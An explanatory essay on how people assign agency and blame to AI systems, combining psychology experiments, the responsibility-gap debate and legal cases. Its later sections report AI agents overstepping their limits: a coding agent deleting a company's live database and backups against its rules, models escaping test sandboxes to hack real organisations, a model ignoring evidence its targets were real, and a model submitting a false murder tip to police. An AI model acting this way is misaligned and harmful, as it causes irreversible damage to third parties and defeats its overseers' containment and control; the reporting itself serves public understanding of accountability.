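AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling a problem AI once a computer has solved it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the best-known version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Hofstadter meant that once someone has programmed a mental ability, people soon stop seeing it as essential to real thinking. The usual example is chess, which many people once regarded as a test of intelligence. Now almost nobody is impressed when a phone plays it well.

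If this is true, people can come to see less in a chess program as they get used to it, even if the program doesn't change. But the complaint is about intelligence, which is different from agency. A player may think that a chess app only calculates and still say that it is trying to take the queen.

Familiarity may not be the cause either. People may downgrade an ability because they have learned how the program does it, or because they have seen a machine that plays brilliant chess but can do nothing else, and realized that chess requires less general intelligence than they thought. Either would be a reasonable change of mind and could happen within a week. The researchers who complain also have an interest in the matter, because they want credit for problems they have solved. Many of them noticed the pattern the saying describes, but the saying alone does not show how often it happens or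 why.

### Three causes that look alike

Gambino and colleagues observed in 2020 that people, technologies and the ways people use them had all changed since the 1990s. This makes it easy to confuse three possible causes of a change in how much agency people see in a machine. The first is a person's own experience with that kind of machine, which this report calls familiarity. The second is the age of the technology, because a machine that has been around for decades is no longer news and no longer surprises even people who have never used it. The third is change in the machine itself. An AI agent that books travel and pays bills does more on its own than a chatbot that only answers questions, so people may see more agency in it.

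Heyselaar kept the machine roughly the same, but the 2022 participants had both grown up with computers and lived at a time when computers were no longer new. In the metaphor survey, all three causes operated at once. Colombatto and Fleming surveyed everyone at one time, so the technology was the same age for all respondents, but heavy users differed from light users in more than experience.

The studies that followed people for a few weeks come closest to isolating experience, since a technology hardly ages in a month. But the machines in these studies changed as people used them. From the second session, Study Bot drew on everything the user had told it before. Day updated its profile of the user each time, and the researchers switched its strategy during the study. Cozmo gained abilities as its owner played with it. If a chatbot seems more like a person in the fourth week, that may be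 because it now behaves more like one. This problem will be common with AI agents, because many of them keep notes on the people they work for.

On this evidence, people have probably become less polite to desktop computers, while the public described AI in increasingly human-like terms for at least a year after chatbots became popular. No study has shown that experience alone makes people see either less or more agency in an AI system. The two trends may have different causes, so neither reliably predicts how people will see AI agents once they are commonplace.

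### A study that could separate them

Zaman and Hale have proposed an experiment that would partly solve the problem. Participants would debate public issues in five sessions, either with an AI system or with a trained person following a script, without knowing which. The researchers would switch the AI's memory on or off and make it more or less agreeable. After each session, participants would rate their partner's mental states and consciousness. Zaman and Hale want to find a "tipping point", a session at which the ratings jump rather than change gradually. Switching off the memory would show how much of any change comes from the AI's memory of the user. But five sessions cannot show what happens as a technology ages.

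That would take a study lasting several years, with an old machine kept in use throughout. Researchers could take an invoice agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and store an exact copy. In 2027 they would recruit bookkeepers who had never used an AI agent. Half, chosen at random, would work with the agent for three months, while the others waited and then used it for the first time. The agent would keep no memories of individual users. In 2030 the researchers would recruit new beginners and give some the stored agent and others the latest one, without telling them which they had.

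Suppose that the participants rated the agent's agency on a seven-point scale, with these invented results:

| Year | Agent | Experience | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 2027 version | first day | 4.0 |
| 2027 | 2027 version | three months | 3.6 |
| 2030 | 2027 version | first day | 3.7 |
| 2030 | latest version | first day | 4.5 |
| 2030 | latest version | three months | 4.1 |

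In 2027, three months of use lowers the rating by 0.4, which is the effect of experience. Beginners in 2030 rate the stored agent 0.3 lower than beginners did in 2027, which is the effect of the technology's age. They rate the latest version 0.8 higher than the stored one, which is the effect of the change in the machine. An ordinary survey might compare the beginners of 2027 with the practised users of 2030. The rating would rise from 4.0 to 4.1, and readers might conclude that familiarity makes little difference, although in this example experience and age both lower the rating and the machine's greater capability offsets the drop.

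A single rating would not be enough, because people can mean different things when they say that a machine did something. The researchers could have the agent make a staged double payment and ask the bookkeepers separately what caused it, whether the agent was pursuing a goal, who was to blame and who should pay. They could also record how the bookkeepers describe the mistake to a colleague, to see whether their use of agentive language changes along with their answers.

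The hardest part would be finding beginners in 2030, because anyone who has avoided AI until then will be unusual and may distrust it for reasons that also affect the ratings. The stored agent could also seem slow and clumsy to people who have heard about better ones, so some of the effect of age would be disappointment.

Researchers can compare older and newer machines now, because they can still run open-weight chatbots released in 2023. They could give people a 2023 model and a current one on the same afternoon, without labels, and ask how much agency they see in each. If people saw much more agency in the newer model, that would suggest that much of the rise in human-like metaphors came from better machines.

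## Does seeing a machine as an agent take blame off people?

Suppose the bookkeeper decides that the invoice agent really did choose to pay the timber merchant twice. The bookkeeper could condemn that choice and still blame the furniture maker and the developer as much as before. They would have to get less blame only if there were a fixed amount to go round. Compensation does work like that, because the firm is £4,000 short and whatever one party repays, the others no longer owe. But the total blame can grow when another culprit is found. If the police learn that a third person drove the getaway car, the two people who robbed the shop are no less guilty.

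Whether researchers notice this depends on how they ask. Suppose one group reads that the software "processed" the second bill, and another reads that the software "decided to pay" the bill. Both groups rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. In these invented results, the last two columns convert the ratings into shares of 100%.

| Party | Rating, "processed" | Rating, "decided" | Share, "processed" | Share, "decided" |
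| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent | 20 | 70 | 10% | 28% |
| Bookkeeper | 40 | 40 | 20% | 16% |
| Furniture maker | 60 | 60 | 30% | 24% |
| Developer | 80 | 80 | 40% | 32% |

Only the agent's rating differs between the two groups, so the second group blames the developer as much as the first does. Yet the developer's share of the blame falls from 40% to 32%. When an experiment makes people divide 100% of the blame between the parties, assigning more to the machine must leave less for someone else.

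### Giving the AI a mind

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies that used both ways of asking. In the first, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo app that labelled a user's Black friends as gorillas. They divided responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and rated how much of a mind the AI had, including its ability to plan and feel emotions. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI and three fewer for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly.

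That was only a correlation, so Joo next tried to change how much mind people saw in the AI. Some participants read about a plain AI system that had, for instance, prioritized hospital staff for Covid vaccines. Others read that the system was called Tay, was 30 years old and tall, liked hiking and had a dog. This time the 163 participants rated each party's fault separately. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI more, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not blame anyone else significantly less. In a third study, 101 people went back to dividing 100% of the blame between the parties, and the company's share fell again.

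So the company received less blame only when participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame, which meant that blaming one party more required blaming another less. Joo suggests that the difference may also arise because people who rate parties separately find it harder to tell their roles apart. Either way, the evidence that seeing a mind in a machine reduces blame on its maker is weak. The third study's results only just reached significance, on a test for change in one direction, and the company always received more blame than the AI, even when the AI had a name and hobbies.

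### An AI agent that robs banks

Newer experiments use scenarios closer to today's AI agents. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and rated the AI and its user separately.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
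| --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and power, and chose hacking | 73 | 49 |

Between the first two versions, the user's blame falls by 37 points and the AI's rises. The user in the second version never asked for a crime, which is reason enough to blame them less, so the drop need not mean that blame moved from the user to the AI. The second and third versions make a better comparison. The AI goes from choosing a method to choosing its own goal, a large increase in independence, and neither blame rating changes. With just over 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small change.

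People did blame the user less when the story included another human party. In a later study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests. People judged the user less harshly than before, even though the user in this version had left the AI unsupervised, and judged the AI about the same. The developer's blame did not differ significantly between this version and one in which the user asked for the hacking and the developer had ignored its test results.

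But people can also divide blame among machines without being required to. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, covers driving, medicine and military decisions in three studies with 628 people in total. In one of them, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less, whether the parties were human or machine. People therefore sometimes treat blame a little like a fixed sum, even though it isn't one. A company that wants to protect its staff from blame might do better to describe its software as a chain of components than as a single agent.

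### When the person and the machine both make a mistake

People usually work alongside machines, and when something goes wrong, often both have failed. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, final version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about cars with two drivers. One drives while the other watches and can take over, and either can be a person or a machine. In some stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the second wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. In others, the first driver heads for a pedestrian and the second fails to step in, so both are at fault.

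When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, with no significant difference between human and machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study and 13 in the second. In the second study, the machine's side received an average blame rating of 76 when a car with no human driver killed a pedestrian. The rating was 60 when a person was supposed to be watching and also failed to act, although the machine had made the same mistake.

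Here a person's carelessness reduced the blame on the machine, which is the reverse of the worry that machines take blame off people. It probably reduced the blame on the car's maker too, since Awad and colleagues averaged the ratings for the car and the car company. They feared that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers of partly automated cars, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed. Because of the averaging, their results can't show how much of the leniency went to the company, which is what would matter to a jury. The difference between human and machine disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

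*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in all. In the studies, a bank employee and a partner handle loan applications, and something goes wrong, such as discrimination against qualified applicants. The story doesn't indicate which of them caused it. People held the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

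Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that participants thought the AI had little freedom to act differently, which made the employee seem to be the one with a choice. How much mind people saw in the AI did not explain the result. The employee is in much the same position as the operator in a moral crumple zone. If this explanation is right, the extra blame on the employee could shrink if people come to think that AI agents have real discretion, but the experiments didn't test this by making the AI more independent. The experiments were also not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their predictions and analysis beforehand.

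People do not go easier on the machine in every experiment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies, including one by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations tested. It also describes work by Lima and colleagues on harm caused by machines, in which people held both developers and users responsible and expected developers to pay more. Lima and colleagues treat people's willingness to blame an AI as separate from how they judge its designers and users. For example, someone could be angry with a chatbot and still expect the company to pay for the harm.

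### When a jury can't blame the AI

Courts, unlike psychologists, often have to divide a fixed total of blame. American juries may have to assign fault in percentages, and an AI system can't have a share because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise have given the AI. They recruited 199 mock jurors online, and each considered two of four invented cases. In one, an AI agent deleted a company's business data after someone at the company had ignored two emails recommending backups.

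At first the jurors could divide fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the jurors who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it deleted the data without asking, and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately. Another gave it 35% but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Blaming the AI had little to do with seeing a mind in it. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with how much agency people saw in the AI systems they used themselves and 0.11 with how much feeling they saw in them, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

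The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide the 100% again. Three jurors who had started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript show how differently people did this:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
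| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror treated the AI's fault as the deployer's. The law treats employees' fault similarly. In a Pennsylvania case cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for all 64%. The second juror kept everyone's relative share the same. The third moved fault onto the victim and the user, leaving the deployer with less than it had at the start.

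In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Most of this was rescaling, like the second juror's, but in 27% the victim or the user received more blame than rescaling would explain. The shift could leave victims with less compensation, because American courts commonly reduce it by the victim's own share of the fault, and users tend to have less money than the companies that deploy AI. The experiment had no comparison group that judged the cases without the AI on the list, so it can't show that blaming the AI first caused the shift. But it does show that jurors who blame an AI don't simply mean the company.

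A jury has divided the fault for a real crash like the ones in Awad's stories. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside, killing her and badly injuring him. In August 2025, jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which argues Tesla's side, notes that they held the driver primarily responsible.

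The jury blamed the human more than the maker, as Awad and colleagues would have predicted, but it still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. About $43 million of this was compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Punitive damages don't have to be a share of a fixed total, so the jurors could hold the driver mainly responsible and still punish Tesla severely. The comparison is loose, because a man hunting for his phone is more obviously careless than a driver who fails to step in, and nobody knows what the same jury would have decided about an ordinary car.

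The verdict may be overturned or reduced on appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation asked that court in July 2026 to strike the punitive damages, and business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked it to throw out the whole verdict. The appeal was still pending that summer.

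### Does it matter how people describe the accident?

In the 1920s, the American motor industry sent newspapers ready-written accident stories on the assumption that wording affects blame. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, using three versions of a news story about one invented crash. The first version's headline, reproduced in Pedal Love's tip sheet for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), was "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side", which mentions neither a driver nor a car. Another version focused on the driver, and a third added context such as the number of fatal crashes that year. The first version made readers blame the pedestrian more.

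The pedestrian version left out whoever had done the hitting, rather than making the car the subject of the sentence. Its effect is therefore better evidence that leaving people out of a story protects them from blame than that naming a machine does. An article republished by the Bloustein School at Rutgers University, where two of the researchers worked, still concludes that reporters should never write that a car did something when its driver did. The same worry applies to "the agent deleted the files", and regulators have objected to companies calling an AI "rogue".

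*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested the effect of agentive language about an AI's mistake more directly. In the study, 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the chatbot merely generated the recommendation. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately.

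The wording made almost no difference to the average blame ratings. The AI scored 50 when described as an agent and 49 when described as a tool, and the company scored 72 and 69. The researchers argue that these averages are misleading because the ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Using a statistical model suited to such data, they found that agentive wording raised blame for the AI among students with little experience of AI, and lowered blame for the company. These effects are fragile, since they appear only in the model, and the company's average blame was slightly higher with agentive wording. The two versions also differed in more than wording, because only the agentive one called the advice an error.

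A much larger experiment found little effect of human-like wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the texts used human-like wording, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other version referred instead to the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about jobs, safety testing, losing control of AI and AI's effect on society. They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility in short stories, such as one where a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours.

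When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three rankings of responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other. A single reading can still change people's opinions. A further group of 97 people, who read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, came away with a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Even those articles did not noticeably change how people ranked users and developers.

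The crash-report result and this one can both be right. Goddard's readers judged the same crash they had read about, and a headline that leaves out the driver gives them one less person to blame. Hou's readers learned about AI in general, then judged separate events that were described to everyone in the same way. Being told that language models "think" gave them no information about who set up the restaurant's chatbot. Hou and colleagues also measured mainly general opinions, after one session, and their ranking of three parties is too coarse to detect a small change in blame. They leave open the possibility that years of such language have an effect that one session does not.

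For the furniture maker, the wording of its own incident report probably matters more than whether newspapers say that AI thinks. "The agent paid the supplier twice" is accurate, but it leaves out the manager who let small payments through without a second check. The report could keep that sentence and add another about the manager's decision, so that readers would know about a decision they could blame someone for.

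### Does experience change who gets the blame?

Very little research addresses this directly. The best evidence comes from the Dr. A.I. study, which asked the students how much experience they had with AI. Those with more experience blamed the AI less (a correlation of −0.29). The least experienced quarter rated its blame at 60 out of 100 on average, and the most experienced quarter rated it at 34. But experience was almost unrelated to how much they blamed the company (−0.03) or the patients (0.02). If these students blamed the AI less because they were used to it, they did not blame the company or the patients more as a result.

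Like the one-time survey of ChatGPT users, this study can't show that experience was the cause. Most of the students had little experience with AI, and half rated theirs at 10 or below out of 100. The researchers suggest that experience protects people against the influence of agentive wording, and this was true of the students' ratings of the AI. But the wording had a stronger effect on how the more experienced students rated the company, so it might still change how much people blame the company even when they are too familiar with AI to blame the chatbot.

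Joo also measured familiarity with AI, and found that controlling for it did not change the link between seeing a mind in an AI and blaming it. None of these experiments followed the same people as they got used to a system. In the blame experiments, participants judged an AI they had only read about, so they had no experience of its successes or failures to weigh against its mistake. A bookkeeper who has watched the invoice agent pay several hundred bills correctly would judge the double payment with that record in mind.

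## Who is being held responsible for what AI agents do?

These experiments used invented cases, but in 2026 companies, regulators and courts had to work out who was responsible for real damage done by AI agents. Their arguments often repeat those in a debate that the philosopher Andreas Matthias began in 2004.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the machine will do. The operator then takes responsibility for using the machine, but the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

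No manual can do this for a machine that learns as it works. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's program had changed itself since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors beforehand, because the lift learns by trial and error. Having an expert check every decision would not solve the problem, because people want these machines where experts are scarce or too slow. Matthias thinks society will not give the machines up, so they will cause more and more harm that nobody had enough control over to deserve the blame.

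Nyholm replies that such machines rarely act alone. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and would give new orders if necessary, so we blame the adult. An automated car is in a similar position, because people choose its destination and its maker monitors it and updates its software. Nyholm thinks the hard question is which of these people is most responsible. He suggests asking who can stop the machine, who is best placed to watch it, whose preferences it follows and who broadly understands how it works. For the invoice agent, these questions do not identify one person, because the bookkeeper can stop it, the furniture maker set its task and the developer understands it best.

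Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, objects on more practical grounds that if unpredictability excused designers, they would have a reason to make their machines less predictable and to take bigger risks at other people's expense. Sætra borrows Thomas Hobbes's distinction between performing an action and owning it. A representative can act on behalf of someone else, who owns the action. The team behind DeepMind's AlphaGo could not have foreseen the moves it used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but on this view the moves still belonged to people.

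Matthias is right that a developer often can't foresee a particular action, but Nyholm's example of the randomising device showed that this alone excuses nobody. Matthias considers whether a manufacturer might know how often its lifts perform badly, but dismisses the point in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Yet people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A furniture maker who knows that the agent duplicates one payment in a thousand can't predict which payment it will duplicate, but can decide whether to let it pay bills without a second check.

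Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody can stop the machine. Nyholm accepts that a real responsibility gap could arise if people lost all control of a robot, but he thinks we should not judge today's machines by that case. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a gap is not necessarily a problem. One of Matthias's examples suggests why. If a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. This is easier to accept when a vehicle is lost than when a person is injured. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

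### A deleted database and a test that escaped

In late April 2026, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. Most headlines described the incident as an AI gone rogue, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent also had access to a credential that allowed it to delete the data, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation.

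The confession doesn't show that the agent met Nyholm's test of understanding criticism. It also doesn't identify who left the credential where the agent could access it, which PocketOS would need to know to prevent another deletion.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026), reporting on this intrusion and similar ones by Anthropic's models, wrote of AI technology that had "staged real-world autonomous hacks". Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, covered both companies' incidents under the headline "AI agents are breaking into companies on their own." By contrast, Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, named the company as the hacker, writing of "OpenAI's hack of Hugging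 Face" and describing the agents as "improperly sandboxed", meaning poorly contained.

### How Anthropic explained its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic described this as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developer did not want.

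The company also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It promised to fix the problem without accepting all the blame. In the same sentence, it said that many factors contributed, and an outside partner had provided the test environments.

Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its explanation. It had found a fourth incident, and it now regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed". One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly said it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in its models.

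Under the new explanation, the model played a larger part in what happened, but Anthropic is no less responsible. The company could share the blame for a misconfigured network with its partner, but it trained the reckless model itself.

Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. That supports Matthias's claim that makers can't predict what their machines will do. But the company then built a replica of one of the tests, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation, but now that it has measured them, it would find it harder to say that a similar incident was unforeseeable. As with the programmer whose worm spread faster than expected, novelty is an excuse only for a time.

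In other cases the company has emphasised the test conditions. After a testing institute reported that an agent had tried to persuade real people to run malicious code, Anthropic replied, according to KRDO, that the tests had used "deliberately permissive conditions", with safeguards removed and no specific restrictions on using the internet. This is a fair point about how the model would behave in ordinary use, but it also draws attention to the choices of whoever designed the test.

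### A false tip to the police

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which contained a police form. The company had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website's safeguards flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

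Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the department calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* said that the police had found the AI's "rogue behavior" unacceptable. The department did object to an AI posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide, but it used "unacceptable" to describe the company's delay.

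Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this incident and others like it, which the company says had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic turned off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Matthias foresaw that the creator of a software agent might not learn about a fault until much later, and he counted this as one way creators lose control. Philadelphia police blamed Anthropic for the same kind of ignorance. Their view fits this case better, because Anthropic was running the test and could have checked the model's actions sooner. A developer whose customers run its model on their own machines might have a better excuse.

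### The school in Minab

People also disagree about AI's part in a much more serious case. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Its title presents AI as the betrayer, although the officials' explanation includes human mistakes. The Pentagon had not released its findings when the article appeared.

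Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The software reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

Knowing that a person made the decision doesn't settle who was responsible, because it also matters how much that person could check. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Many people presumably shared the work, but if they had little time and outdated information, blaming whoever approved the school as a target would be another case of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

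### "This anthropomorphizing of these tools"

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman, as Brinsa reports. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told.

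Those records partly support this. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that Mythos 5 was behaving "exactly as instructed, on a false premise". But nobody had told the model to ignore evidence that its targets were real. The PocketOS agent fits Ferguson's description even less well, because it broke its written rules.

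Basing responsibility on obedience is risky because a company could try to escape liability by proving that its agent disobeyed. The law on employees doesn't generally allow this. An employer can be liable for a driver who speeds on a delivery even if its handbook forbids speeding. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI to avoid liability for mistakes. Treating the software as a legal agent may therefore make it harder for a company to escape responsibility than calling the software a tool would.

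Ferguson's comparison also does not specify who "told" the tool to act. In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer was also the user, so blaming the user meant blaming the developer. At the furniture maker's firm, the developer could use the same comparison to say that the customer gave the order. Brinsa considers the developer, the deployer and the user separately because each may have been able to prevent the harm.

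Ferguson's record suggests that he wouldn't hold developers responsible for everything. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, because he objected to punishing a company for how other people might misuse its product. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. On the day of his dissent, he supported action against DoNotPay, a company accused of deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Brinsa reads the two cases as showing that Ferguson cares about what a company knew, controlled and did, not just what its product can do.

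Ferguson's speech did not change the law, but it came as the FTC was opening an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed the two developers, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry could show how much of his argument the agency will turn into formal charges.

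### Can a crime have no criminal?

Ferguson thinks Congress should see whether existing law works before adding to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that current law is enough, warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both views.

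The difficulty is that the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents, though he agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators. An employee who breaks into a rival's computer has the necessary intent, but if an agent does so during a badly contained test, the agent isn't a person in law, and the people who ran the test may not have intended any break-in.

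That is a gap in a statute, unlike the one Matthias described. He argued that blaming the makers would be unfair, whereas Weil's concern is that the law may not hold them liable even when they deserve blame. Congress could fix Weil's problem by rewriting the statute, and the problem does not affect every kind of liability. A company that was hacked might still sue the developer for negligence, which does not require intent, though it would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused its loss.

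### What courts and legislatures have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

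The tribunal described Air Canada's chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", although Schneier attributes those words to the airline. The tribunal was summarising what Air Canada's argument seemed to imply, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's actual argument was weaker, so the most famous example of a company blaming its chatbot is partly the tribunal's description. The tribunal decided the case under the ordinary law on careless statements, and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Its decisions don't bind other courts.

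In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, Schneier reports. Google had argued that users could check the information. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier notes that the ruling may be overturned. In a similar case, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. That case was still open when Schneier wrote.

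Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, say that they could not have foreseen it, or point to other people's fault. A developer can therefore still make Matthias's argument by saying that nobody could have predicted the agent's action, rather than that the agent acted alone. If the furniture maker sued the developer in California, the developer could also point to the missing second check on small payments.

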